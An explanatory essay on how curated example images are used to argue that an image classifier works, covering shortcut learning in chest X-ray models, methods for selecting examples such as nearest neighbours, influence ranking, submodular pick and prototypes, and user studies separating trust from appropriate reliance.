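# Example images as grounds for trusting an image classifier: what they show, what they cannot prove, and which checks go further

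## What a set of example images is asked to prove

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example a photograph as "wolf" or "husky", or a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its developers usually have to convince somebody else that it works, such as a hospital that might buy it. They often search a collection for images that the classifier labels correctly and show a dozen of them. After agreeing with all twelve labels, viewers tend to trust the program.

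Dataset search means ranking or filtering a collection of images by how a model responds to them, to find examples to look at. Curated examples are images that a person or a rule has selected for display, rather than a random sample.

It is reasonable to look at examples. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that developers often overestimate their models' accuracy and that a good test score may not carry over to real use. They recommended also inspecting individual predictions, preferably with an explanation for each. In *How do visual explanations foster end users' appropriate trust in machine learning?* (2020), every example-based display raised the trust of the 33 participants, though displays that were hard to understand risked raising it inappropriately.

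### How an image classifier works

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a network with 6,963,081 of these values on chest X-rays. Developers give such a network a training set of labelled images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the values until the network's outputs match the labels, so nobody writes a rule for recognising pneumonia.

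To estimate how the program will do on new images, developers run it on a held-out test set, which plays no part in the training. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from their two main hospital systems into the training set and 20% into the test set, and used the remaining 10% to choose settings such as when to stop training. Medical studies often report an AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

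A network computes a label from an image's pixels in a series of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new numbers, which are the network's internal representation of the image at that depth. A unit is a single neuron, a channel or a learned direction inside the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

Researchers can find out what information a representation holds by training a small extra classifier on it, called a linear probe. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes to the image-processing half of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text together. But a representation can hold information that has little effect on the predicted label. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example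 of a model for tissue slides that had encoded the hospital, though its disease predictions hardly depended on it. A filter that removed hospital information cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease only fell from 0.982 to 0.961.

### Three claims

People use a display of correct predictions to support at least three different claims:

- These particular predictions are right.
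- The model gives the right label at a stated rate on a stated kind of image (the accuracy claim).
- The model gives its label because of the part of the image that ought to decide it (the evidence claim).

Anyone who can read the images can check whether the predictions shown are right. Nearly everyone can do this for huskies, but checking X-rays takes a radiologist or a later diagnosis. If all twelve labels are correct, the examples show only that the classifier was right about those twelve images.

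The accuracy claim needs a rate and a population, as in "right on 90% of adult chest X-rays from this hospital". "Works well on X-rays" is too vague to be proved wrong. The natural evidence for an accuracy claim is a random sample of the population, which curated examples are not. A program that chose between two labels by coin toss would still get about 500 of 1,000 images right, more than enough to fill a set of correct examples.

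The evidence claim is about why the classifier gave the label it did. When viewers see a correctly labelled X-ray with a visible lesion, they assume that the lesion produced the label, because they would have used it themselves. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticise two assumptions behind much interpretability work: that a method of displaying a model faithfully represents the model, and that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. In their view, researchers too often leave both unverified, and a striking picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful.

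They recommend stating hypotheses that could turn out false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same demand and lists heatmaps, which mark the pixels credited with a prediction, among the tools that help intuition but don't necessarily yield a testable claim. An evidence claim can be tested. If the lesion decides the label, removing an irrelevant mark from the corner of the X-ray should leave the label unchanged. If the label changes, that counts against the claim.

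### Why the evidence claim matters

How a model gets its answers matters, even when they are right, because it may be relying on a shortcut. A cue is any property of an image that a model could use to choose a label, and a shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the data at hand but has no proper connection to it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows. Photographs of cows mostly show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

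Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that different research communities have different names for the same problem. One of these names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Ordinary testing can miss the problem, they explain, because the test set often contains the same accidental correlation as the training set. The score then stays high until the model is given images where the correlation has changed.

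Zech and colleagues found something close to this in real X-rays. They trained a network on pooled images from two American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. Ranking the pooled test images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame.

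The drop in Indiana is not conclusive by itself, because Indiana supplied only 39 positive cases and its patients and labelling procedure differed from those of the other two systems. Another experiment in the same study is more convincing. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the two rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Making the hospital a better predictor of disease therefore improved the internal test score but worsened performance elsewhere.

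*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar loss, with predictive performance falling by half on X-rays from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to be safer, but it had the same problem.

A shortcut can even lead developers to pick the worse of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with text, where the cues are easy to see, by training a classifier to tell atheist from Christian newsgroup messages. It scored 94.0% on the held-out test. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were atheist. On newly collected web pages on the same subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A version with many of these accidental cues removed scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but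 higher on the new pages, at 69.0%.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by putting a drain in the chest, so many X-rays with that label show a drain. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and co-workers in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The patients without a drain are the ones who may still need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on such a cue may transfer well to new hospitals and still be of little clinical use. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their failure on systematically different data, but a drain detector might pass many tests on such data. The drain counts as a shortcut because people judge that a diagnosis should not rest on signs of its own treatment.

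Newer models show signs of the same thing. For MedCLIP, Pedersen and colleagues measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. They interpret their results cautiously because three of the five images they checked by eye were annotated "no drain" but clearly showed one. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) includes a supplementary experiment in which a general-purpose model classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the top concepts behind its answers was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

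### Trust and appropriate reliance

Increased trust in the model is a poor measure of whether a display has succeeded. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what people observably do with its advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, likewise hold that higher trust is not desirable in itself.

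Suppose a classifier is right on 90 images in 100 and a doctor accepts all 100 labels. The doctor is right 90 times, which may be better than working alone, but over-relies on the classifier for the other ten. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the doctor is complying and would have accepted any label. Few studies so far measure this difference. Raees and Papangelis found 22 papers that met their criteria among 729 search results.

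People can keep following bad advice for some time if they don't find out that it is bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed reasoning questions with a chat assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants followed the always-wrong assistant no less often than the always-right one. These numbers may not transfer to image classifiers, which don't argue for their answers as a chat assistant can. But a viewer of curated correct predictions is in a similar position, because the display contains no wrong labels to practise rejecting.

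The evidence claim also has a practical use for people who rely on the classifier. A doctor who knows only that a pneumothorax model is 90% accurate can expect ten errors in a hundred cases but can't tell which cases will be wrong. If the doctor also knows that the model depends on chest drains, they have reason to distrust a negative result for a patient who has no drain.

### An invented case with two models

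Suppose a collection holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with a disease that shows up as a lesion and 500 from healthy people. Some of the X-rays carry a small hospital tag in the corner. The tag has no medical meaning, but the hospital that uses it sees most of the sick patients, so the tag appears on 450 of the X-rays from sick patients and 50 of those from healthy people.

| | Tag | No tag | Total |
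|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The tag is a shortcut. It agrees with the proper evidence in 900 of the images. The other 100 are conflict cases, where the shortcut and the proper evidence point to different labels. They show 50 diseased patients without a tag and 50 healthy people with one.

Model A classifies images by whether it detects the lesion. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased images it labels diseased) and specificity (the share of healthy images it labels healthy) are both 90%, with or without a tag. It therefore labels 450 of the 500 diseased images and 450 of the 500 healthy ones correctly, or 900 of 1,000 (90%).

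Model B ignores the lungs and labels every tagged image diseased and every untagged image healthy. It is right on the 450 diseased images with a tag and the 450 healthy images without one, which is also 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

The two models match on more than overall accuracy. Each correctly identifies 450 diseased patients and misses 50, and each correctly identifies 450 healthy people and labels 50 as diseased. Both have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 90% of their "diseased" labels are correct. Any score computed from these four counts is the same for both models.

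Real networks rarely rely on only one kind of evidence. The one that Zech and colleagues trained on pooled data still did better than guessing in Indiana, so it had presumably learned something about both lungs and hospitals. But the accuracy claim is equally true of both invented models, while the evidence claim is true only of Model A. Someone searching the collection for correct predictions would find 900 to choose from for either model.

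## How to search a dataset and choose which images to show

A developer who wants to show twelve of those 900 correct predictions needs a rule for choosing them, and different rules can produce very different displays from the same model and images. The simplest rules use only the model's output. More elaborate rules start from one image and find similar ones, or select a small set to represent the whole pool, which is the collection the developer is searching.

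### Highest class score

A classifier normally gives each image a score for every class, often scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and assigns the class with the highest score. To select images by score, a developer runs the model on the whole pool, sorts the images by their score for one class and takes the highest-scoring ones. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) used a variant of this rule as a baseline, treating images that scored above 0.9 as typical examples of a class and images that scored below 0.1 as unusual ones.

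The top of the list shows the images the model assigns to a class most confidently. It leaves out borderline images, where a doctor would most want help, and it may consist of near-copies of one easy image. A high score also doesn't mean the label is right. Suppose Model B, the invented classifier that uses only the hospital tag, gives all 500 tagged X-rays the same top score for "diseased". Fifty of those people are healthy, so twelve images from the top of the list will include about one mistake on average. If the developer replaces any mistakes with correctly classified images, the display shows twelve sick patients with lesions, and every image has a tag in the corner.

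An alternative is to rank images by how hard it is to change the label the model gives them. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* measured this by counting the small pixel changes needed, each calculated to push the model towards an error. Participants averaged 57.1% on the study's task with images chosen this way, and 49.4% with images chosen by class score.

### Random samples of all images and of errors

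To show a random sample, the developer picks images with a random number generator and shows all of them, including those the model got wrong. The share of images the model labeled correctly estimates its accuracy on the pool. The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of images. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 images and almost 9 for 12.

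Twelve random images are too few to measure accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will classify all twelve correctly 28% of the time ($0.9^{12}$). They can also miss rare cases. If 1% of patients have a pacemaker, a random dozen will include none of them 89% of the time. A random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from, so one from Mount Sinai and NIH would not have shown how much worse Zech and colleagues' network did on images from Indiana.

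A random sample of errors shows how a model fails. The developer compares the model's labels with the true ones, collects the mistakes and draws from them at random. Both invented models make 100 errors, but they make them on different images:

| | Errors of Model A | Errors of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tag | 45 | 0 |
| Diseased, no tag | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy, tag | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy, no tag | 45 | 0 |

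Any twelve errors by Model B will all be conflict cases, either sick patients without a tag or healthy people with one. Twelve errors by Model A will include only one or two conflict cases on average. A viewer who looks at the corner of the X-ray and thinks of the tag could work out from the errors what Model B is doing.

Showing only errors makes any model look bad, because twelve mistakes look the same whether the model is wrong on one image in ten or one in a thousand. The developer therefore has to give the error rate as well. Finding errors also takes a lot of labeling. If a model is 90% accurate, someone must supply the true labels of about 120 images to find twelve errors.

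A sample of errors also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images are mislabelled and the model is actually right 90% of the time. About 108 images will then count as errors, but in nine of them the model is right and the label is wrong. These bad labels account for about 8% of the apparent errors, although only 1% of all the images are mislabelled.

### Nearest neighbours of a given image

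When a viewer wants to know about one prediction, such as the label for their patient's image, the developer can show that image's nearest neighbours, the stored images whose internal representations are closest to its own. To find them, the developer picks a layer and compares the lists of numbers it produces for each image. Common measures are Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths.

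The choice of layer strongly affects which images count as similar. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, Liu and Arık (2020) chose four layers, from early to late, of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they trained a second program that compressed the activations to 20 numbers and grouped the images into 15 clusters. They could then rank training images by distance from a test image in these compressed spaces, with an adjustable weight for each layer.

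With most of the weight on early layers, the neighbours matched in colour and shape but often came from different classes. One early-layer cluster held both a cat and a frog, which had similar outlines and greyish-green colours. With most of the weight on late layers, the neighbours mostly came from the same class but could look quite unlike the test image. Late-layer clusters could also divide a class into smaller groups. One held only horses' bodies facing in one direction, although the horse class also included pictures of heads.

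The late-layer neighbours of an X-ray are therefore likely to be other X-rays that the model labels the same way, whatever they look like. Its early-layer neighbours may share little more with it than exposure and framing.

Liu and Arık preferred equal weights and compared the result with people's sense of similarity, using a second network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection with finer classes. In 316 trials, 18 users saw a test image and chose the most similar of twelve training images. Three of the twelve came from the equal-weight method, and three were neighbours according to the network's final features. Users chose an equal-weight image 130 times and a final-feature neighbour 56 times. This doesn't show that the equal-weight neighbours better represent the network, because the rankings came from the second program, whose labels agreed with the network's for only 61% of images on CIFAR-100,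 compared with 92% on CIFAR-10.

The developer must also decide whether to show only neighbours that have the predicted label. A mixture of labels among the neighbours can warn the viewer that similar images had different diagnoses, and this filter hides that warning by removing every neighbour that doesn't support the prediction. If Model B's last layer records only whether there is a tag, all 500 tagged X-rays are equally close to a new tagged X-ray. Ten neighbours drawn from them will include, on average, one X-ray of a healthy person, which the filter would remove.

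Liu and Arık recommend the filter as a way to increase trust. They propose judging similar examples by how much they incline people to accept the prediction, though they acknowledge that the prediction may be wrong. By that standard, examples that persuade people to accept a wrong label would count as good.

### Searching by image region

An X-ray can resemble another one because of the heart, the lungs or the tag, and a distance between whole images doesn't separate these. Ulrich and Fong (2022), in *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, built a tool that searches for part of an image instead. It works as follows:

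1. The user picks a layer of the network, a pool of images and a query image, and highlights a region of the query image.
2. The tool computes the layer's feature map for the query, a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. It shrinks the highlighted region to the size of the grid, sets everything outside it to zero, crops the result and lays the remaining numbers end to end as a vector $q$.
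3. It slides the same shape across the feature map of every image in the pool, which gives a vector $d$ for each possible position.
4. It scores each position by cosine similarity, $\frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$, and displays the image regions with the highest scores.

The tool stores the feature maps in advance, so searches are fast. Ulrich and Fong report an average search time of 0.26 seconds for 50,000 images and expect the tool to be most useful for pools of around 100,000.

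One of their examples is a chest X-ray that a network had correctly labelled as showing an enlarged heart. When they highlighted the heart, the closest matches were hearts of other patients with the same condition, while highlighting a lung returned patients with mixed diagnoses. The top results for the two searches looked only slightly different, but the difference was clearer when they plotted the similarity scores of all the images in the dataset. For the heart, patients with the condition tended to score higher than those without it, while for the lung the two distributions were nearly identical.

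They conclude that the prediction is correlated with the heart region. This is weaker than claiming that the classifier used the heart as evidence, because nobody altered the heart to see whether the predicted label changed. A position in a late layer of the network can also draw on a wide area of the image, so a match at the heart may partly reflect its surroundings.

The similarity scores matter because a search returns images even if nothing in the pool is a good match. In another example, searches that began with mosque photographs of the kind the network is usually tested on returned other mosques. Searches that began with a sketch of a mosque and an unusual photograph of one returned images with similar textures instead, at much lower scores. Without the scores, a reader could not tell that these matches were weaker. Ulrich and Fong describe the tool as qualitative and advise pairing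 it with quantitative analysis.

### Training images ranked by influence

Influence ranking tries to find the training images that affected a prediction. An image can be close to another in the network's representation without having affected how the network labels it. A developer could measure a training image's effect by removing it, training the network again and seeing how the prediction changes. Doing this for every image is far too slow for a large training set, so developers estimate the effect.

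The estimates start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. Its gradient is a list of how fast the loss would change as each of the network's adjustable values changed. An influence function combines the gradients for a test image $j$ and a training image $i$:

$$I(i,j) = -\nabla L(\text{test}_j)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{train}_i)$$

$I(i,j)$ estimates how the test loss would change if training image $i$ had slightly more weight, so a negative value means the training image is helpful. $H$ is a table of the training loss's second derivatives, with a row and a column for every adjustable value. For the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, $H$ would have about 48 trillion entries, which is why developers approximate it or do without it.

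The top of this ranking often looks strange. As Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, explain, influence functions tend to favour mislabelled images and outliers, because these have large gradients. The same few images then come up for many different test images. Bacha and George use the cosine similarity between the two gradients instead:

$$S(i,j) = \frac{\nabla L(\text{test}_j) \cdot \nabla L(\text{train}_i)}{\|\nabla L(\text{test}_j)\|\,\|\nabla L(\text{train}_i)\|}$$

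A cosine score near 1 means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other, and a negative score means that the step would increase that loss. The images at the top of this ranking look more like the test image. Bacha and George chose this score partly because of earlier evidence that the examples it finds make sense to people. But the score ignores the size of the gradients, so it can understate the effect of a mislabelled image that influenced the prediction.

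Even a correct ranking does not show which part of a training image mattered. Bacha and George use training feature attribution to find that part. They find the training images with the highest or lowest gradient similarity to a test image. They then calculate how sensitive that score is to each pixel of the training image, average the result over noisy copies, and draw a heatmap on the training image. The heatmap depends on the test image. In one training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlighted the person when the test image showed a person and the dog when it showed a dog.

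In one experiment, a network was trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. In a misclassified test image, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted mainly the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square because that image didn't have one. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

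This is an advantage over looking at the test image alone, because a shortcut's absence from that image can also cause an error. However, the researchers had planted the square and knew where to look for it. A real shortcut may be harder to recognise in a heatmap, particularly if it covers the whole image, as a difference in exposure does.

Their numerical check supports the heatmaps to some extent. For 1,000 pairs of images, they kept only the highlighted pixels of one image, replaced the rest with an average value, and gave the network one more training step on it. Keeping the top 10% of pixels reduced the loss on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%. But they had held the edited images out of training, so the check shows which pixels would help in a further step, and only indirectly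 which pixels the network had learned from.

### Submodular pick

Every rule so far scores images one at a time, so any of them could choose twelve images that all illustrate the same point. Ribeiro and colleagues designed submodular pick to choose a varied set, using explanations from LIME, their method for explaining single predictions. LIME hides random combinations of an input's parts, which are words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then records how the model's output changes and fits a weighted sum of the parts to the results.

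Submodular pick has four steps:

1. Explain every prediction in the pool and put the results in a matrix $W$. Each row is an instance (a document or an image), each column is a feature, and $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of instance $i$.
2. Give each feature an importance, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so that features which explain many instances count for more.
3. Define the coverage $c(V)$ of a set of instances $V$ as the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of them. A feature that appears twice counts once.
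4. Start with an empty set and keep adding the instance that increases coverage the most, until the set reaches the number $B$ that the viewer is willing to look at.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix of five documents and five words, in which every weight is 0 or 1. They describe only documents 2, 3 and 5, so the entries for documents 1 and 4 below are invented to complete the arithmetic.

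| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

The word f2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Documents 2 and 3 each cover a total importance of 2 + 1.41 = 3.41, more than any other document, and the procedure takes document 2 because it comes first. Document 3 then adds nothing, since the viewer has already seen f2 and f3. Document 1 would add 1 and document 5 would add 2, so the procedure takes document 5 second. The pair covers 5.41 of a possible 6.41, missing only f1. A random pair would cover 4.19 on average.

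Finding the best set in a large pool is computationally hard because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Greedy selection is a good substitute because coverage is submodular, meaning that an instance never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set inside it. This property guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with random choice in a simulation on product reviews. They added ten accidental features and trained pairs of classifiers that performed about equally well on validation data, though one did at least 5% better on the test data. A simulated user distrusted every accidental feature that appeared in the explanations and chose between the classifiers on that basis. The user identified the better classifier more often with examples selected by submodular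 pick than with random ones, especially when there were only a few examples. Real people may not recognise accidental features so reliably.

The guarantee applies only to coverage of what LIME reports, so a set of images can reach 100% coverage and still mislead if the explanations are wrong. The importance formula also favours common features, so a shortcut that affects only a few images is likely to rank last, as f1 does in the example.

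Features are also harder to match across images than across documents. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document it appears in, but the seventh patch of one photograph is unrelated to the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, but leave this to future work.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that typical examples are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, first selects prototypes, which are examples typical of the dataset, and then criticisms, which are examples the prototypes represent badly. Among photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021)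 applied the method to CIFAR, and the aeroplane images selected as criticisms had white backgrounds or showed planes with unusual shapes.

The method needs a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For a pool of $n$ images $x$ and a set of $m$ prototypes $z$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is:

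$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity within the pool, which the choice of prototypes can't change. The second is twice the average similarity between the pool and the prototypes, and the third is the average similarity among the prototypes. A small MMD therefore requires prototypes that resemble the pool without resembling each other too much. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title, writes this as an objective to maximise, relevancy minus redundancy:

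$$J = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

The search is greedy again, adding whichever image improves the objective most. To find criticisms, the method compares how densely the pool and the prototypes cover the neighbourhood of each image $x$, using the witness function:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x,z_j)$$

A large positive value means that the prototypes under-represent images like $x$, and a large negative value means that they over-represent them. The method selects images where $f$ is far from zero, with a term that favours variety.

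For the 1,000 invented X-rays, suppose the kernel is 1 for two X-rays with the same diagnosis and the same tag status, and 0 otherwise. With one sick tagged patient and one healthy untagged person as prototypes, relevancy is 0.9, redundancy is 0.5 and $J$ is 0.4. With two sick tagged patients, $J$ would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The method therefore picks one prototype from each of the two large groups, and neither is a conflict case.

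The witness function is 0.05 for conflict cases and −0.05 for the others. These values are equal in size, so all the images are equally good candidates for criticism. The choice then depends on the variety term, which prevents choosing two images that the kernel treats as identical. Four criticisms will include one image from each cell of the original table, so two of them will be conflict cases. Four random images would include 0.4 conflict cases on average.

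This depends on a kernel that can tell the groups apart. Developers often measure similarity in a layer of a network, and the software library Xplique, from the research project DEEL, lets them choose the layer. If they used Model B's own representation, and it recorded only the tag, there would be just two groups of 500. One prototype from each would match the pool exactly, so the witness function would be 0 everywhere and the method would find nothing to criticise. The search would miss the conflict cases because Model B doesn't distinguish them from the other images in their group. A separate network that registers lesions as well as tags could find them, but the display would then describe the pool and wouldn't show what Model B responds to.

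The 63% guarantee applies to prototypes only if the kernel meets certain conditions. Under one set of conditions that Jitkrittum gives for a pool of $n$ images, the similarity between any two different images must be at most $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$ of an image's similarity to itself. For 1,000 images that is about one billionth, so the kernel treats all images as almost completely different and is of little use for finding typical ones. By Jitkrittum's account, a Gaussian kernel meets the requirement only if it is narrow enough for the size of the pool, although DEEL's documentation states simply that the Gaussian kernel meets it.

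In the X-ray example, adding even the best third prototype lowers $J$ from 0.4 to 0.34, but the guarantee assumes that adding an image never lowers $J$. The guarantee's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the greedy search may still work well. Developers still use it, and *TraNCE* (2025) selects prototypes for visual concepts, such as an eye or a mouth, with the same objective.

### What to state beside a display

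Viewers can't recover the selection rule from the images. Twelve correct X-rays may be a lucky random sample, the highest scores in the pool or the survivors of a long search. The developer therefore needs to state four things:

- **The pool.** This includes how many images it holds, where they came from and whether the model trained on them. Influence ranking has to use training images, but an accuracy claim needs images that the model hasn't seen.
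- **The rule.** "Nearest neighbours" is incomplete without the layer, the distance measure and any filter on the label. For prototypes and criticisms the developer should name the kernel and the network that supplied the representation.
- **How many images the developer saw and discarded.** Someone who goes through images in random order and keeps the correct ones will need about 13 images to collect twelve if the model is 90% accurate, 24 if it is 50% accurate and 120 if it is 10% accurate. Discarded searches count too. With a tool that answers in a quarter of a second, it is easy to try fifty highlighted regions and show the one that looks best.
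- **Whether errors were eligible.** If they weren't, a lack of errors in the display is no evidence about the model. If the display consists only of errors, the viewer needs the error rate.

For the invented classifier, a sufficient caption might be: "We drew these 12 X-rays at random from the 900 that the model labelled correctly, out of 1,000 it had not trained on. We excluded the 100 errors and drew only once." The same caption would be true of both Model A and Model B, but viewers would know from it that they could ask to see the 100 errors.

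## What people conclude from example images

A developer can't be sure what viewers will conclude from example images, even with an honest caption. Researchers have tested this, and their results depend heavily on what they measured. Some asked people how much they trusted the classifier, while others recorded whether people accepted its right labels and rejected its wrong ones.

These measures can give different results because a display can make people more willing to accept labels, right or wrong, without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

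Suppose one of the invented classifiers labels 900 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly and 100 incorrectly, and a doctor checks each label. Without example images, the doctor accepts 80% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. The doctor therefore accepts 720 right labels and rejects 60 wrong ones, making 780 correct decisions. With three similar X-rays beside each X-ray, the doctor accepts 95% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. That means accepting 855 right labels and rejecting 20 wrong ones, for 875 correct decisions.

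The doctor's score has risen from 78% to 87.5%, but the doctor now accepts 80 of the classifier's 100 errors instead of 40. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 15. The score rose only because most of the labels were right. If half of them had been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score from 70% to 57.5%.

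Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that research on explaining models has focused too narrowly on trust. They say this has led researchers away from established experimental methods that produced more defensible knowledge about people and explanations.

### Stated trust

Liu and Arık measured trust directly, using photographs of magnetic tiles. Their network labelled each tile as defective or not and was right 94% of the time. In each of 419 trials, one of 16 users saw a tile, the network's label and three supporting images, and rated their trust in the label from 1 to 5. Users did not see the labels of the supporting images.

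| How the researchers chose the supporting images | Mean trust, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Similar images with the predicted label | 3.91 ± 0.24 |
| Similar images with any label | 3.67 ± 0.23 |
| Random images with the predicted label | 3.01 ± 0.22 |
| Random images with the tile's true detailed label | 2.95 ± 0.27 |
| Random images with any label | 2.59 ± 0.26 |

Most of the increase in trust came from similarity. Similar images with any label produced more trust than random images with the predicted label, even though some of the similar images may have had a different label from the predicted one. The intervals for the two kinds of similar images overlap, so it isn't clear that restricting them to the predicted label increased trust further.

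A mean of 3.91 may be reasonable for a network that is right 94% of the time. But the averages combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether users trusted the right ones more. If the researchers drew the tiles at random, only about 25 of the 419 trials would have involved a wrong label, or about five for each kind of supporting image, which is too few to detect over-reliance. Liu and Arık weren't trying to detect it, since they judge examples by how much users' acceptance of a prediction increases, whether or not the prediction is right.

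### Ratings of right and wrong predictions

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) analysed right and wrong predictions separately. They recruited 349 people online for two experiments using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each participant saw a series of digits with the labels a neural network had given them, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each label was correct. Some participants also saw each digit's three nearest neighbours from the training set. The others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so that both groups had a similar amount to look at.

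The nearest neighbours made wrong labels seem slightly more correct:

| | With nearest neighbours | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment (165 people) | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment (184 people) | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Right labels, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

The differences were statistically significant only for wrong labels. An earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane had found the same pattern. The examples moved participants' ratings of wrong labels toward agreement, but the effect was small, and every group still clearly disagreed with those labels. Adults are experts at reading digits, so they are hard to convince that a 6 is a 0.

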